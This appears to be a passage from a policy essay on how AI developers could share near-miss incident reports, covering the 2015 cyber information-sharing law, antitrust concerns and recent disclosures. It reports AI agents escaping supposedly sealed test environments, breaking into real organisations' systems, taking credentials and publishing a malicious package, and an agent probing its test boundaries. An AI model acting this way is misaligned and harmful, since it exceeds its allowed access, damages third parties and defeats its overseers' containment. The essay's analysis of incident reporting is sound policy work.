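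The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent. Much of that drop occurred because one large contributor, a federal agency, stopped sharing. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, a commentary from the law firm Wiley, attributes low use of the channel to worries about liability, a narrow definition of what companies may share, too much low-value information and too little information from the government in return.

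Companies had legal protection for sharing throughout those years, so protection alone was evidently not enough. The Act's text on govinfo also forbids agencies from requiring a company to contribute indicators in order to receive them, which would be an obvious way to prevent free-riding. Private exchanges can set that condition, and the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, requires every member to contribute.

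An AI exchange could adopt the same rule, but requiring a minimum number of reports would be a mistake. A security company has a steady supply of material from attacks on its customers, whereas a careful AI developer may have few near misses, and a quota would encourage it to send trivial ones. It would be better to require members to search their logs when asked and answer within a set time, which even a company with nothing to report could do.

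### What the 2015 Act exempts

Antitrust law treats agreements between competitors with suspicion, because they can be a cover for raising prices or dividing up customers. An article in Lawfare describes a former obstacle to sharing information about cyber threats as partly a matter of perception, because before 2015 companies' lawyers advised against sharing even where the legal risk may not have been real.

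Congress responded with the Act. Under section 1503(e), as published on govinfo, private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The exemption does not cover fixing prices, dividing markets, or exchanging customer lists or plans for future competition.

This would cover part of a report about the blocked agent. The developer could probably share the technique its agent used and any security flaw it tried to exploit. An engineer's account of why nobody acted on earlier alerts might count as help with an investigation. A report about the payment agent probably falls outside the Act, because paying a supplier twice is not a cyberattack. The launch date of an unreleased model would also fall outside the Act, and the custodian should remove the date anyway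 to protect the sender's identity.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update.

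In early December 2026 the Act was in force, but only until 11 December. It had already lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years and the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, will support a long renewal only if it also limits how officials deal with social media companies.

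Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the long-term authorisation ended, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Existing members already have agreements and habits. AI developers would be more like the new organisations, so an uncertain law may matter more to them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found similar concerns in November. Experts told the office that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, Bureaucracy Times reported.

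### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

The public argument about antitrust in 2026 has mostly been about whether developers could agree to slow down, which is more ambitious than sharing near-miss reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In September, paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

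Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration has been hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A later Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

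The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts in November whether an agreement to slow or coordinate releases of new capabilities should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Their reasoning applies even more strongly to near misses, because telling a rival that an agent got through a firewall does not restrict what either company sells or when. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argued that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

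The opposing argument is that legal uncertainty deters some cooperation, and that this goes unnoticed because the cooperation never happens. Felstead made this argument about frontier developers in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that antitrust concerns may have limited a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only models that were already public. The companies could also have left out unreleased models to protect their secrets.

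Antitrust enforcers have some reason to be cautious even about safety data. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms gain from sharing partly because it weakens price competition. Passing reports through a custodian and keeping prices and release plans out of them would remove much of that concern.

Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for near misses. The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The new guidelines could include an example of a lawful near-miss exchange. In 2014 the two agencies said in a similar statement about cyber threats that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, though, and the September lawsuit shows that they are willing to sue.

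### Anthropic's search of its own records

Two days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three intrusions by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

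The review covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. In the worst case, a model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran.

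Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed the intrusions, and neither had the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach. Some of the evidence had been in the records since April, and Anthropic found it within two days of starting to look.

The two companies' failures had different causes. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting an unknown security flaw, while Anthropic's models used a connection that should not have been there. Patching OpenAI's flaw would not have helped Anthropic. OpenAI's disclosure helped because it raised the question of whether any test that should have been sealed had reached the internet. A custodian could have asked every developer that question without naming anyone, so a heavily edited report can still be very valuable.

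Sharing would have been more valuable earlier. If a developer had privately reported in March that an agent was probing the boundaries of its test environment, and others had checked their own, Anthropic might have prevented all three intrusions. It is unclear whether anyone had such a near miss to report by then.

These disclosures are much weaker evidence of whether developers would volunteer a near miss that nobody else knows about. Hugging Face had already announced its breach when OpenAI came forward, and investigators might well have traced it to OpenAI. Anthropic had to notify three victims, any of which could have gone public, and it was answering a question that journalists and regulators were already asking every developer. In terms of the game, both companies faced most of the harm from exposure whether or not they reported, so reporting added little. A developer whose firewall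 stops an agent at night could keep the incident private, so all the harm from exposure would come from its decision to report.

Anthropic may also have gained from the comparison with OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) called its "bitter rival". Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing but listed ways in which its own incidents were different, including that its newest model stopped after identifying the target as real. Those differences were reasonable to report, and reporting them also made the disclosure less damaging. The first company to admit a new kind of failure does not have this advantage.

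Later disclosures are somewhat better evidence. Anthropic reported the visa applications, and OpenAI published six internal incidents, before outsiders had linked either company to them. But both were under intense scrutiny by then, and OpenAI had still not published most of the losses of control that it described to California's investigators. A stronger test would be whether developers reported the attempts that their own safeguards had stopped in a month when they were under little scrutiny. An auditor would check the logs to see how many they had left out.
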